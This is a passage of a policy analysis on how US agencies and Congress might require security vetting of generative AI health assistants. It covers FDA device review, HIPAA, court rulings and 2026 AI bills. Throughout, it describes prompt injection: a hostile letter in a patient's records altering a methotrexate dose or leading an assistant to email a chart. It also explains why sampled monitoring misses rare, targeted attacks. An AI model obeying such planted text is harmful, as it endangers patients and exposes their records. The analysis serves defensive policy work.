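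Clinical confirmation would add little evidence about whether a device can resist attacks. Records from past patients contain few, if any, letters written to attack the device, and actors playing patients aren't trying to break into it. A device could perform well in shadow deployment for a year without being attacked.

### A confidential file on the model

The small company behind the arthritis program cannot inspect the model it relies on. To help, the paper suggests a *foundation model device master file*, like the master files the FDA already accepts from other suppliers. A model's developer would give the agency information in confidence, and device makers could cite it in their own submissions with the developer's permission.

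According to Innolitics, the contents could include:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- its known failures in healthcare, and its scores for different groups of patients
- its guardrails and whether it can supply audit logs
- the developer's commitments to announce updates

Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer whose remarks appear in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to a file on a gel capsule. The capsule's manufacturer may not want to tell a drug company exactly what it contains, but the FDA needs to know before it can assess the drug. The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but it accounts less well for updates. A developer may replace a model several times a year, and the FDA can learn little about the new version from a file on the old one. The promise to announce updates might therefore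 be more useful to a reviewer than the description of the architecture.

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any use in a device, and that each maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A maker can cite the file without reading it, so if the file describes the model's weakness to planted text, the FDA would learn of it but the maker may not. The reviewer could then ask about clinic letters, and the maker might not know why.

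Filing would also be voluntary. The paper concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such a file useful. Large developers probably earn most of their revenue outside medical devices, so gaining a few more device makers as customers may not justify the work. Training data details are commercially sensitive even in a confidential file, and a commitment to announce every update would constrain a company that changes its models often. However, Innolitics suggests that developers could use the disclosures to win business from device makers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already seek health startups as customers. A developer might well file if it expected its competitors to do so.

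A master file has an effect only when a device maker cites it, so it would do nothing for the consumer assistant or ordinary chat as long as OpenAI submits neither to the FDA. Whether Congress should make the file compulsory is a separate question.

The paper separately asks how makers can detect and respond to a change in someone else's model, for example through contracts or technical controls. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a fixed nightly performance test would be enough to catch an unannounced change. The maker of the arthritis program could run such a test cheaply by keeping files on a few hundred invented patients, some containing hostile letters, and comparing each night's doses with the previous night's. The maker would learn that something had changed, but by then some clinics might have used the new version for most of a day.

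### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after release.

The paper describes several kinds of monitoring. A maker could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals to check that the device still meets the same thresholds, and could also watch for performance drift. Independent clinicians could read a sample of real inputs and outputs. The FDA asks whether software agents could do some of this monitoring. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the maker's own model.

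Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. It says a study before sale examines one version of the device on one group of patients, months before launch, and a small company may go bankrupt paying for it. Monitoring can find failures nobody predicted, and it continues as long as the product is on the market. The firm has a stake in the issue because it helps device makers through FDA review, and the analysis's author proposed this same trade to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024. But its argument about the limits of a one-time study is sound, especially for products that change as often as OpenAI's consumer assistant.

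Lenz doubts the FDA will follow through. The agency's guidance on weighing benefits and risks already says that data collected after sale may allow it to authorise a device whose effectiveness remains in question, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, whereas those for review before sale seem to fit existing processes. Device makers may also object to more monitoring after sale. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in general, the trade group AdvaMed opposed duplicative or prescriptive new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive, and preferred to rely on existing quality rules and a risk-based approach.

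The trade may have merits for clinical performance, but it is a poor one for security. Ordinary faults show up in samples because they recur. If an assistant gives a bad answer in one of every thousand conversations, clinicians who read 10,000 conversations should find about ten. An attack, however, can be rare and aimed at particular people. Suppose a planted letter corrupts one conversation for each of ten patients, and clinicians read a random 1% of all conversations. They have about a 10% chance of reading even one of the ten, and the clinician who reads it must also notice the sentence in the letter that corrupted it. Drift monitoring would miss ten bad answers among millions.

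Repeating the benchmarks is more useful, provided they include attacks. A maker that reruns its attack tests whenever the model changes learns something that no test before launch could have shown, which is a good reason to require monitoring in addition to a check before release. If the FDA let monitoring replace part of that check, it would weaken the requirement of security vetting that HIPAA most clearly fails to meet, and patients would be exposed while the maker collected its data. The agency could accept more uncertainty about how well a device treats arthritis and still require full security evidence before sale, although the paper's trade concerns a device's benefits and risks as a whole.

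### Which products the proposals would reach

The FDA says it would evaluate the finished product that people use, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This has a security advantage, because the most dependable protections are outside the model. But if fifty companies each built a device on the same model, every company would have to test for the same weakness, and a developer that sells only the model would never undergo FDA review.

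More important for general-purpose assistants, the paper assumes that a product is a medical device and does not say which functions are. Its examples include questions about poison ivy and chest pain, which people ask ChatGPT every day. The paper ranks the answers by risk but does not say whether the FDA has authority over a general chatbot that gives them. An answer about chest pain would rank near the top of the grid whatever product it came from, but whether anyone had to test that product first would still depend on its intended use.

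The exam might discourage companies from accepting that their products are devices. A developer that accepted this would face ten elements of benchmarking, some form of clinical confirmation and continuing checks, while a competitor that described a similar assistant as a source of information would face none of these requirements. The FDA would have to settle or enforce the boundary between devices and information sources before the rest of the framework could have much effect on consumer assistants.

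### More than 500 comments

The docket drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the country's main business federation, supports the two scales but proposes limiting their effect. The Chamber would use them to decide how much evidence a maker needs, but leave a device's class and route to market to the existing rules. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because the line between informing people and directing them is not obvious. It also worries that sharp steps in the requirements would tempt makers to design products around the grid's boundaries instead of reducing the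 danger. This worry is fair, since companies that sell decision support already have a reason to show doctors a list of drugs when one answer would be clearer.

In its letter, the Chamber wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device at all, including under the exclusions Congress wrote in 2016. Critics of consumer chatbots agree that this question comes first, though they would probably answer it differently.

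The Chamber disagrees with the FDA about patients, arguing that a tool is not riskier simply because a patient uses it. It contrasts software that gathers information for a future appointment with software that recommends an immediate change of medication. The contrast holds for two separate products, but a chatbot can do both within a few minutes, depending on what the patient asks. The possibility of attacks also makes the FDA's caution easier to defend, because a patient at home has no doctor who might notice a strange dose and stop it.

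The Chamber's other main objection in the letter is to the word "competency". It would rather test defined tasks under defined conditions than imply that a system has general, human-like competence. Planted text can make models give recommendations that don't match the knowledge they have, which supports this objection, although the Chamber does not base it on security. Testing by task suits the arthritis program, which has one task, but it is hard to see how a maker would list the tasks of a general assistant.

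Foundation model developers had at least indirect input into this letter, because they are among the Chamber's members and it drew on their views, along with those of device makers and health systems. Its positions are therefore a compromise among companies with different interests. For example, a device maker would like the model's developer to disclose more, and the developer may prefer not to.

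Generation Patient, a patient advocacy group, has asked for wider oversight of chatbots. A framework that covers only medical devices would not provide that, even if its exam were demanding.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, a principle the Chamber could also support. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have been more specific, lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices and arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

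Providers have an interest in this outcome because it would move liability away from them. They are also largely right, because few hospitals could test a model properly themselves. But for the arthritis program, "technology companies" could mean either the small company that sells the program or the developer that trained the model. The FDA's paper puts the burden on the small company, although only the developer can retrain the model.

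## What the agencies could do without a new law

The FDA could demand a security review of the consumer assistant under existing statutes. It would first have to declare that ChatGPT's connection to medical records is a device, and be ready to defend that in court. HHS has no comparable option under HIPAA, because Congress fixed the kinds of organisation the law covers. Both agencies could do much more about the hospital assistant.

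### Steps open to the FDA

The quickest step is a warning letter, in which the FDA tells a company that it is selling an unauthorised device and asks how it will correct this. WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, received one in July 2025 over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called the feature a wellness tool, but the FDA held that such an estimate is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. WHOOP disputed this publicly, and six months later the FDA loosened its wellness guidance to allow some blood pressure estimates. A warning letter takes the agency little work, but it doesn't stop sales. If the company refuses to comply, the FDA has to go to court or back down.

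The FDA could also issue guidance on software for patients. It could announce, for example, that it expects to review any function that reads a person's linked records and gives advice on changing a prescribed dose. Guidance doesn't bind companies, but many would probably respond. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" while their makers wait for the agency to clarify what it wants.

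Third, the FDA could end enforcement discretion for devices that run on a foundation model and read patient charts, while keeping it for simple apps. Congress would not have to act, but courts expect an agency to explain such a reversal and to consider companies that relied on the old policy.

Section 524B would then apply to any health feature that is an internet-capable device, once its maker had to file a submission. The section also lets the government add security requirements by regulation, which may be the FDA's most useful unused power. A regulation could require makers to have outside testers try prompt injection on each major version of a device before release. Unlike the cybersecurity guidance, it would be binding. It would cover the arthritis program immediately, but would cover the consumer assistant only if the FDA treated the record connection as a device.

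### Steps open to HHS under HIPAA

HHS can ask more of the organisations that HIPAA already binds. Its enforcement office, OCR, could announce that a hospital's risk analysis is incomplete unless it covers prompt injection, and could audit AI vendors without waiting for a breach. HHS could also finish its revision of the Security Rule and extend the yearly vendor verification to cover how vendors' models handle hostile text. It would probably have to ask for public comment again first, because its 2025 proposal did not include such a test.

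These steps would make the hospital assistant more secure, but the government still would not examine it before the developer supplies it to the hospital. HIPAA lets HHS set standards for protecting health information and punish organisations that violate them, but it does not create a licensing system for products.

The argument for bringing the consumer assistant under HIPAA too has two steps, and both are weak. The statute allows HHS to add other "financial and administrative transactions" to the list that makes a provider a covered entity. HHS could add the transfer of a record to a patient's app, then argue that a company whose chatbot interprets blood tests is a provider. But sending a test result to a patient's phone is hardly a financial transaction, and calling it an administrative one would turn a provision about paperwork into a general privacy law.

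HHS has already lost a smaller case over HIPAA's reach. In guidance first issued in December 2022, it warned hospitals that tracking software on their public web pages could collect protected health information if it recorded a visitor's internet address and that she had read a page about a disease. Hospital groups sued. In June 2024 a federal judge in Texas threw out that part of the guidance, reasoning that such data do not reveal why someone visited the page and so do not identify anyone's health condition. HHS dropped its appeal. That case concerned what information hospitals must protect, and HIPAA plainly covers hospitals. An attempt to extend HIPAA to a new kind of organisation would be harder to defend.

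### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA has tested how far its device powers extend to fast-changing software. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which was meant to examine the company as well as the product. A company that showed it could build, monitor and repair software well would get a shorter review for each new device.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why this did not work. The agency enrolled only nine companies because federal law requires White House approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. It could compel them to supply only what existing law already required. They volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare.

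The FDA also limited formal use of the approach to devices going through De Novo review, which left few devices to test. Any requirements it set for one of those devices would have applied to every later device claiming equivalence, including devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation.

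Pre-Cert was meant to replace part of the normal review, so its failure does not mean that the FDA lacks the power to add security questions to that review. The feature of De Novo review that spoiled the pilot could help here. If the first health assistant to seek authorisation had no suitable predicate, the FDA could write requirements on planted text for the whole device type, and later assistants that used the first as their predicate would have to meet them.

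The pilot also produced evidence against approving OpenAI as a trustworthy company and letting it release models as it likes. The FDA found that appraising the company could not replace cybersecurity review of the individual device for all moderate-risk devices, and that device-specific review was especially valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. An assistant that reads charts and discusses methotrexate would be both novel and higher-risk.

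### The laboratory test ruling

The most serious recent defeat for the FDA's device powers concerned laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and performs itself instead of buying a kit. They include many newborn screening tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025), the FDA had long maintained that these tests were devices but had chosen not to enforce the device rules against them.

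In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out that leniency over four years. It argued that the tests had changed since the 1970s, when hospital laboratories ran small numbers of them by hand. Large companies were now selling complex tests nationwide, the agency said, and a wrong result could lead to the wrong treatment. It estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests from nearly 1,200 laboratories and cost a total of $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over two decades.

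Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of a federal trial court in Texas struck down the whole rule. Papagiannopoulos sets out the reasoning in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA argued that the chemicals and instruments used in a test together form a system that is itself a device. Judge Jordan answered that every term in the device definition, from "instrument" to "implant", refers to a physical object, whereas a laboratory test is a professional service. He compared it to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which is not a device even though the radiologist uses one. He also noted that Congress had created a separate system for overseeing laboratories, which would have been largely pointless if the FDA already had that authority.

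The judge also counted the FDA's decades of leniency against it. If the tests had always been devices, laboratories had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by a policy that the FDA could withdraw at any time, and he found that implausible. The government did not appeal, and the FDA rescinded the rule in September 2025.

Judge Jordan relied on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a June 2024 Supreme Court decision. Since 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one it has held consistently since soon after Congress passed the law. Congress can also expressly leave a matter for an agency to decide.

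Papagiannopoulos writes that the outcome in Texas might have been different under the old approach. In *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025), Ropes & Gray expects the ruling to encourage challenges to other FDA regulations.

OpenAI could use much of this reasoning if the FDA claimed authority over its consumer assistant. It could point out that the agency watched chatbots answer health questions for years without asking for a submission, and that a commissioner publicly said the chatbots were "simply providing information". The argument gets stronger the longer the FDA waits, because its inaction looks increasingly like a settled view that these products are not devices.

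But the FDA would have an argument that it lacked in the laboratory case. No other federal programme reviews the medical accuracy or security of consumer chatbots, so OpenAI could not argue that Congress had given that work to another programme. The laboratory ruling also came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

How much authority the FDA claimed would matter too. The laboratories had also invoked the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic or political importance, but Judge Jordan did not need to apply it. A rule that required FDA permission for every chatbot that answers health questions would give a court a strong reason to apply it. A rule limited to assistants that connect to medical records would be easier to defend.

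### Whether software can be a device at all

The Texas ruling on laboratory tests could also threaten the FDA's authority over software, which might not qualify as a device if a device must be a physical object. Mintz's *A Texas Federal Court Sides with Laboratories* (2025) warns that the opinion implies as much and could lead to lawsuits seeking to free medical software from FDA regulation. Judge Jordan also noted that nobody acquires title to an article when a laboratory runs a test. Similarly, a ChatGPT subscription gives the user access to a model on OpenAI's servers, not title to it. National Law Review's *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule* (2025) asks whether the FDA may, or even must, now reach a different conclusion about software-only products.

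This argument was made before the ruling. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) recounts that Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, told Congress in 1986 that FDA staff were treating software as "some kind of new bedpan". Brannigan accepted that software inside a device was part of the device, but objected to applying the device definition to a program that only evaluates a patient's data and never touches the patient. The FDA still went ahead with draft policies in 1987 and 1989. Kim compares calling such a program a device to classing a method for peeling potatoes as a kitchen appliance, and thinks the definition fits AI even less well because AI relies on statistical patterns instead of written instructions.

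Kim doesn't want less regulation, however, so a developer that cited Kim's argument to avoid device review would be leaving out part of it. Kim objects that 96% of AI devices reached the market through 510(k) review, without new proof that they are safe and effective, and suggests moving medical AI to the FDA's drug centre or to a new centre built for it.

The best argument for a broad reading is what Congress has done since. Its 2016 exclusions imply that some software is a device, and in 2022 it wrote section 524B to cover software that a maker has validated "as a device or in a device". Judge Jordan rejected the FDA's view of laboratory tests partly because it would have left another statute with almost no effect. By the same logic, a court should reject a reading that leaves these two provisions with so little effect.

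A 1969 Supreme Court decision also offers support. The Court held that paper discs used to help laboratories choose an antibiotic were drugs, although patients do not take them, and that courts should read the Act broadly to protect public health. The government cited the decision in Texas and lost, but the decision remains good law.

The broad reading seems clearly stronger on this point. The FDA has not reduced its oversight of software since the ruling. Hogan Lovells' *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* describes software that analyses diagnostic data as increasingly subject to the agency's review. Ropes & Gray thinks the court's reasoning would let the FDA regulate algorithms that a company sells for laboratory testing.

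The judge's distinction between products and services is a greater danger to the FDA than his remarks about physical objects. Papagiannopoulos expects companies to invoke it in disputes over decision-support software and telemedicine. It would fit a telemedicine company whose doctors use a chatbot to draft their advice, but not the consumer assistant so well, because trained professionals performed the services in the Texas case and none takes part when the arthritis patient asks ChatGPT about her tablets. Even if software can be a device, the FDA would still have to show that a general-purpose assistant has a medical intended use.

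### Doctors, competency and free speech

Congress has barred the FDA from interfering with a health care practitioner's decision to prescribe or use a legally marketed device for a patient. This limit is narrower than a ban on regulating the practice of medicine, which is how people often describe it. It protects a rheumatologist who uses a cleared dose calculator for an unusual patient, but the company that made the calculator still had to get it cleared first.

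The FDA has still lost a case because of this bar. In 2020 the agency banned devices that deliver electric shocks to stop people with disabilities from injuring themselves, but left similar devices legal for other uses. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021, holding that banning one use of an otherwise legal device interfered with medical practice. Congress amended the law in 2022 to allow such bans.

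The FDA's plan to test generative devices for "competency" has raised a related doubt, because states, not the FDA, license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA seems to have anticipated this objection. In a passage RAPS quotes, the agency says that the way clinicians earn their credentials inspired the approach only "at a high level", and that it would adapt the idea to device law.

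The worry is more reasonable about the label than about the tests. Checking whether the arthritis program lowers a dose when kidney function falls is ordinary device testing, whatever the FDA calls it, but a certificate that an assistant was competent to treat arthritis would be much closer to a licence.

As Lenz noted, the FDA may need new authority for the August ideas on monitoring, though apparently not for those on review before sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the need for legislation an unanswered question. The FDA can already require monitoring after sale through De Novo review, and it can order makers of certain riskier devices to study them once they are in use. But an outside expert quoted in RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot* took that pilot as evidence that the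 agency wanted more authority to request such data. The existing powers may therefore be enough for a security check before release, if the product is a device.

A developer could also object on First Amendment free-speech grounds. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. It held that the ban, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech, and it sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test. The ruling makes it harder to justify regulating health advice on the ground that professionals give it.

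The case involved a licensed person and a state law, so its effect on the FDA is uncertain. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as speech in this sense. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

Security tests are easier to defend here than tests of medical knowledge. A developer would have a serious argument if the FDA refused to authorise an assistant because the agency disagreed with its answers about a treatment. The argument would be weaker if the FDA refused because a stranger's letter could make the assistant email a patient's chart, since the objection would be to what the product does. The methotrexate attack is an intermediate case because the harm comes from the words of the answer. Even there, the FDA would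 be objecting to an outsider's ability to control the answer, and it is hard to see which of the developer's opinions that would suppress.

### How Congress extended both laws before

Congress has usually extended HIPAA and device law after an agency had worked on a problem with the powers it had.

| Problem | What the agency did first | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA did not bind contractors directly | HHS made hospitals impose duties on them by contract | Bound business associates directly in 2009 |
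| Hackable devices | The FDA relied on guidance and general quality rules | Added section 524B in 2022 |
| Software that changes after clearance | The FDA accepted change plans for individual devices from 2020 | Authorised the plans in 2022 |
| A dangerous use of a legal device | The FDA banned the use, and a court struck down the ban | Allowed such bans in 2022 |
| Laboratory-developed tests | The FDA tolerated them, then issued a rule that a court struck down | Considered several bills and passed none |

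The case in the first row is the closest parallel to that of AI developers. HHS could not regulate a hospital's billing company in the early 2000s, so it regulated the hospital's contract with that company. When Congress later regulated the contractors directly, it built on definitions and security rules HHS had already written.

The same 2009 law gave companies that keep consumers' health records outside HIPAA a temporary duty to report breaches, enforced by the FTC. It also told HHS to study what privacy and security rules those companies should follow. HHS reported on the gaps in 2016. Congress has not filled them, and a court would probably take this history as a sign that HHS cannot fill them alone.

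The last row shows how a failed bill can weaken an agency's claim to authority. In 2022 the Senate's draft of a law on FDA fees included a new system for reviewing laboratory tests. Congress left that system out of the package it passed that December, which did include section 524B. According to Ropes & Gray, Judge Jordan cited such failed bills in his 2025 ruling as evidence that Congress had not meant the FDA to regulate the tests. If Congress considered a bill to give the FDA authority over health chatbots and then dropped it, OpenAI could argue that Congress had not meant the FDA to regulate them either.

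In the four successful cases, Congress wrote existing agency practice into law. Very little such practice exists for consumer assistants. The FDA has never reviewed one, and it has not yet claimed that connecting a chatbot to a patient's records makes the chatbot a device.

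## Four ways to build a mandatory security check

Congress could build a mandatory security check for health assistants in at least four ways. It could widen HIPAA, treat the health features of general-purpose products as devices for security purposes only, require model developers to file security evidence with the FDA, or create a separate review of the models. Bills introduced by 2026 come fairly close to the HIPAA option and the model review, but their sponsors were mainly worried about privacy and catastrophe. Attacks such as planting a sentence in a clinic letter to manipulate an assistant don't fit either concern very well.

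### Widening HIPAA to consumer products

HIPAA does not cover consumer assistants because their developers are not on the law's list of covered organisations. Congress could extend that list to any company that holds people's medical records at their request. It could instead write parallel rules for such companies.

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, proposed parallel rules in the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which he introduced in November 2025. His committee approved an amended version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 4 August. The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' page tracking the bill lists no vote by the full Senate. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce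 it.

The amended bill summarised in the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* would have HHS, in consultation with the FTC, write privacy, security and breach rules for companies that hold identifiable health information outside HIPAA. Civil penalties would be modelled on HIPAA's. If the arthritis patient sent her liver result to such a company, the company would have to tell her that HIPAA no longer protected the result, and get her authorisation before selling it. States could generally keep stricter privacy laws.

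Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, advises organisations that handle consumer health data to assess how the bill would affect them. The bill would probably cover OpenAI. However, the committee's examples are health apps, wearable-device platforms and other consumer health technology companies, and a developer could argue that a general-purpose chatbot does not fit any of these categories.

The committee's summary mentions no check before launch. A company could release an insecure assistant and pay a penalty later, as under HIPAA now. To turn the bill into security vetting, Congress would have to bar anyone from offering a product connected to patients' records until it has passed an outside examination. HHS could accredit private security firms to attack each product, and its enforcement office, OCR, could block a launch based on their reports.

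The examiners would test logins, storage and links to services such as b.well, and try to make the assistant send a patient's chart to a stranger. They would have less reason to test whether planted text can change the methotrexate dose in the assistant's answer, because HIPAA protects records rather than treatment. Congress could fix this by defining security to include the answers a product gives. It would also have to apply the check to business associates, or the check would cover the consumer assistant but not the hospital one.

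OCR would be an odd gatekeeper, since it investigates breaches and has never approved products. It could borrow examiners from the FDA, which is part of the same department, but giving the FDA the job might be simpler.

### Devices for security purposes only

Congress could settle the argument about intended use by declaring certain software functions to be devices, whatever their makers intend. It did something similar in 2005, when it declared all contact lenses to be devices, including coloured ones that people wear only for appearance.

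For health assistants, the new text would go next to section 524B. It might define "cyber device", for that section only, to include any function that can open a person's medical records and generate answers about them. OpenAI would then have to submit a security file for ChatGPT's record connection, but would not have to run clinical trials or prove that the assistant gives good medical advice. The text would also have to override the 2016 exclusions, or a hospital assistant could avoid the check by showing doctors a list of options.

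The FDA would review the file and could reject it. The maker could do the testing, as makers of bedside monitors do now, but an entirely new law could require an accredited outside firm to do it. The FDA already lets accredited firms do the first review of some 510(k) submissions, but makes the final decision itself.

A 510(k) comparison, which measures a new device against one already on the market, would be useless here because no older chatbot is secure enough to serve as the benchmark. The statute would need its own standard, such as reasonable assurance that outsiders cannot use text the assistant reads to extract health records or alter its advice. No current model resists every attack, so the FDA would have to set maximum failure rates, with lower limits for advice about insulin than for advice about sunscreen.

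Limiting the review to security makes it cheaper and easier to defend in court, but the security provision would give the FDA no ground to refuse an assistant that is unsafe for other reasons. If an examiner found that the assistant misreads methotrexate schedules without any attack, the agency would have to use its ordinary device powers and prove a medical intended use after all, or write to the developer about its concerns.

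### A required security file on the model

In August the FDA suggested a voluntary master file in which a model's developer would describe the model to the agency in confidence. Congress could make a version of this file compulsory by amending section 524B. A device that runs on a foundation model could then not pass review unless the model's developer had a current security file at the FDA.

This file would cover the model rather than the finished product. It would report how often planted instructions work against the model, what the developer did to keep poisoned data out of training, and which weaknesses the developer knows about. The developer would also have to report new flaws and warn device makers before changing the model. An outside firm could run the test attacks, and the FDA would review the results. If the file were inadequate, the FDA could refuse every device that depended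 on it.

The arthritis program's maker would gain the most. It would no longer have to persuade a much larger company to share information, and it would not have to repeat tests that forty other device makers had already paid for. It should also see a summary of the weaknesses, which the FDA's voluntary version would not guarantee.

But the FDA could not stop the developer from selling the same model to everyone else. A developer that disliked the requirement could forbid customers to use its models in medical devices. It would lose a few customers but could keep offering its own consumer assistant, which the FDA does not treat as a device. Congress could reduce this risk by also requiring the file for any model that a company connects to medical records, which would combine this approach with the security-only device rule.

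### Reviewing the models themselves

The broadest design would check a foundation model before its developer released it for any use. This idea predates AI assistants that connect to medical records. A 2023 framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office proposed an independent body that would license sophisticated general-purpose models only if their developers tested them before deployment.

The main AI bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is less demanding. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a report on each new covered model and their assessments of catastrophic risk before or when they deploy it. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire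 a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator reports at least every six months, but developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

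In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model. There would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

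*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on companies' own security. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

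By December, stronger bills had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who tests | Approval before release? | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private evaluators licensed by Commerce | No | The Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
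| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | No | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Yes | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards | The Secretary of Commerce |

MONITOR and SAFE come much closer to security vetting than FRONTIER does, but neither will become law soon. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

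FRONTIER's definition of catastrophe would also leave out most attacks on a health assistant. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. If someone hid the false methotrexate dose in a template letter that a hospital chain sends to thousands of patients, enough of them might be hurt, but an assistant that repeats a false dose doesn't obviously do any of these things. A hijacked agent that broke into an insurer's computers would come closer to meeting the second requirement.

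Congress could add the manipulation of health advice and the theft of medical records to the risks that evaluators assess. Evaluators could then test a model's resistance to planted text once and use the result for every product built on that model. They would still need to examine each product's permissions and filters.

Anthropic's draft could also interfere with FDA oversight of health products. According to Stanciuc, the draft would bar any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. An FDA order against a medical product would not quite do that, since the model would remain available for other work. But if the product is little more than the model with a connection to health records, its developer could argue that the order suspends the model itself. A final bill should explicitly preserve the FDA's device powers. The restriction in FRONTIER's July text is narrower,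 covering only orders issued on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Which products each design would reach

The next table assumes that Congress adds the launch check to a wider HIPAA, and that a model review covers attacks on health products.

| Case | Wider HIPAA | Security-only device rule | Required model file | Model review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Only if the law covers what users type into a general chatbot | No, unless the chat can open linked records | No | Yes, for the model |
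| Consumer assistant | Yes | Yes | No, unless the FDA treats it as a device | Yes, for the model |
| Hospital assistant | Yes, if the check covers business associates | Yes | Only for functions that go through FDA review | Yes, for the model |
| Built-on device | Yes, if the maker handles identifiable data | Yes, if it can open patient records | Yes, if it goes through FDA review | Yes, for the model |

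The last column also depends on size. Under FRONTIER's July text, a startup could offer an assistant built on a smaller model that no one had checked. Commerce could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, so the law might not cover capable models if developers learned to train them with less computing.

On the four tests of vetting, the details of a bill matter as much as the design.

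| Proposal | Mandatory | Before release | Judge other than the developer | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassidy's bill, as summarised | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wider HIPAA with a launch check | Yes | Yes | Yes, HHS | Yes |
| Security-only device rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, the FDA | Yes |
| Required model file | For models in reviewed devices | Before the device's release, not the model's | Yes, the FDA | Over the device only |
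| Model review, as in FRONTIER | Yes | No | Yes, a licensed evaluator | Only for imminent catastrophe |
| Model review, as in MONITOR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three versions pass all four tests, so the choice among them depends on what examiners would look at under each. Under MONITOR, they would examine the model that answers all users' questions, including those of people who never link a record. Under the security-only device rule, they would examine a particular product with its permissions switched on, and could find out what happens when a hostile letter arrives. Under a wider HIPAA, they would examine much the same product, but through a law about information.

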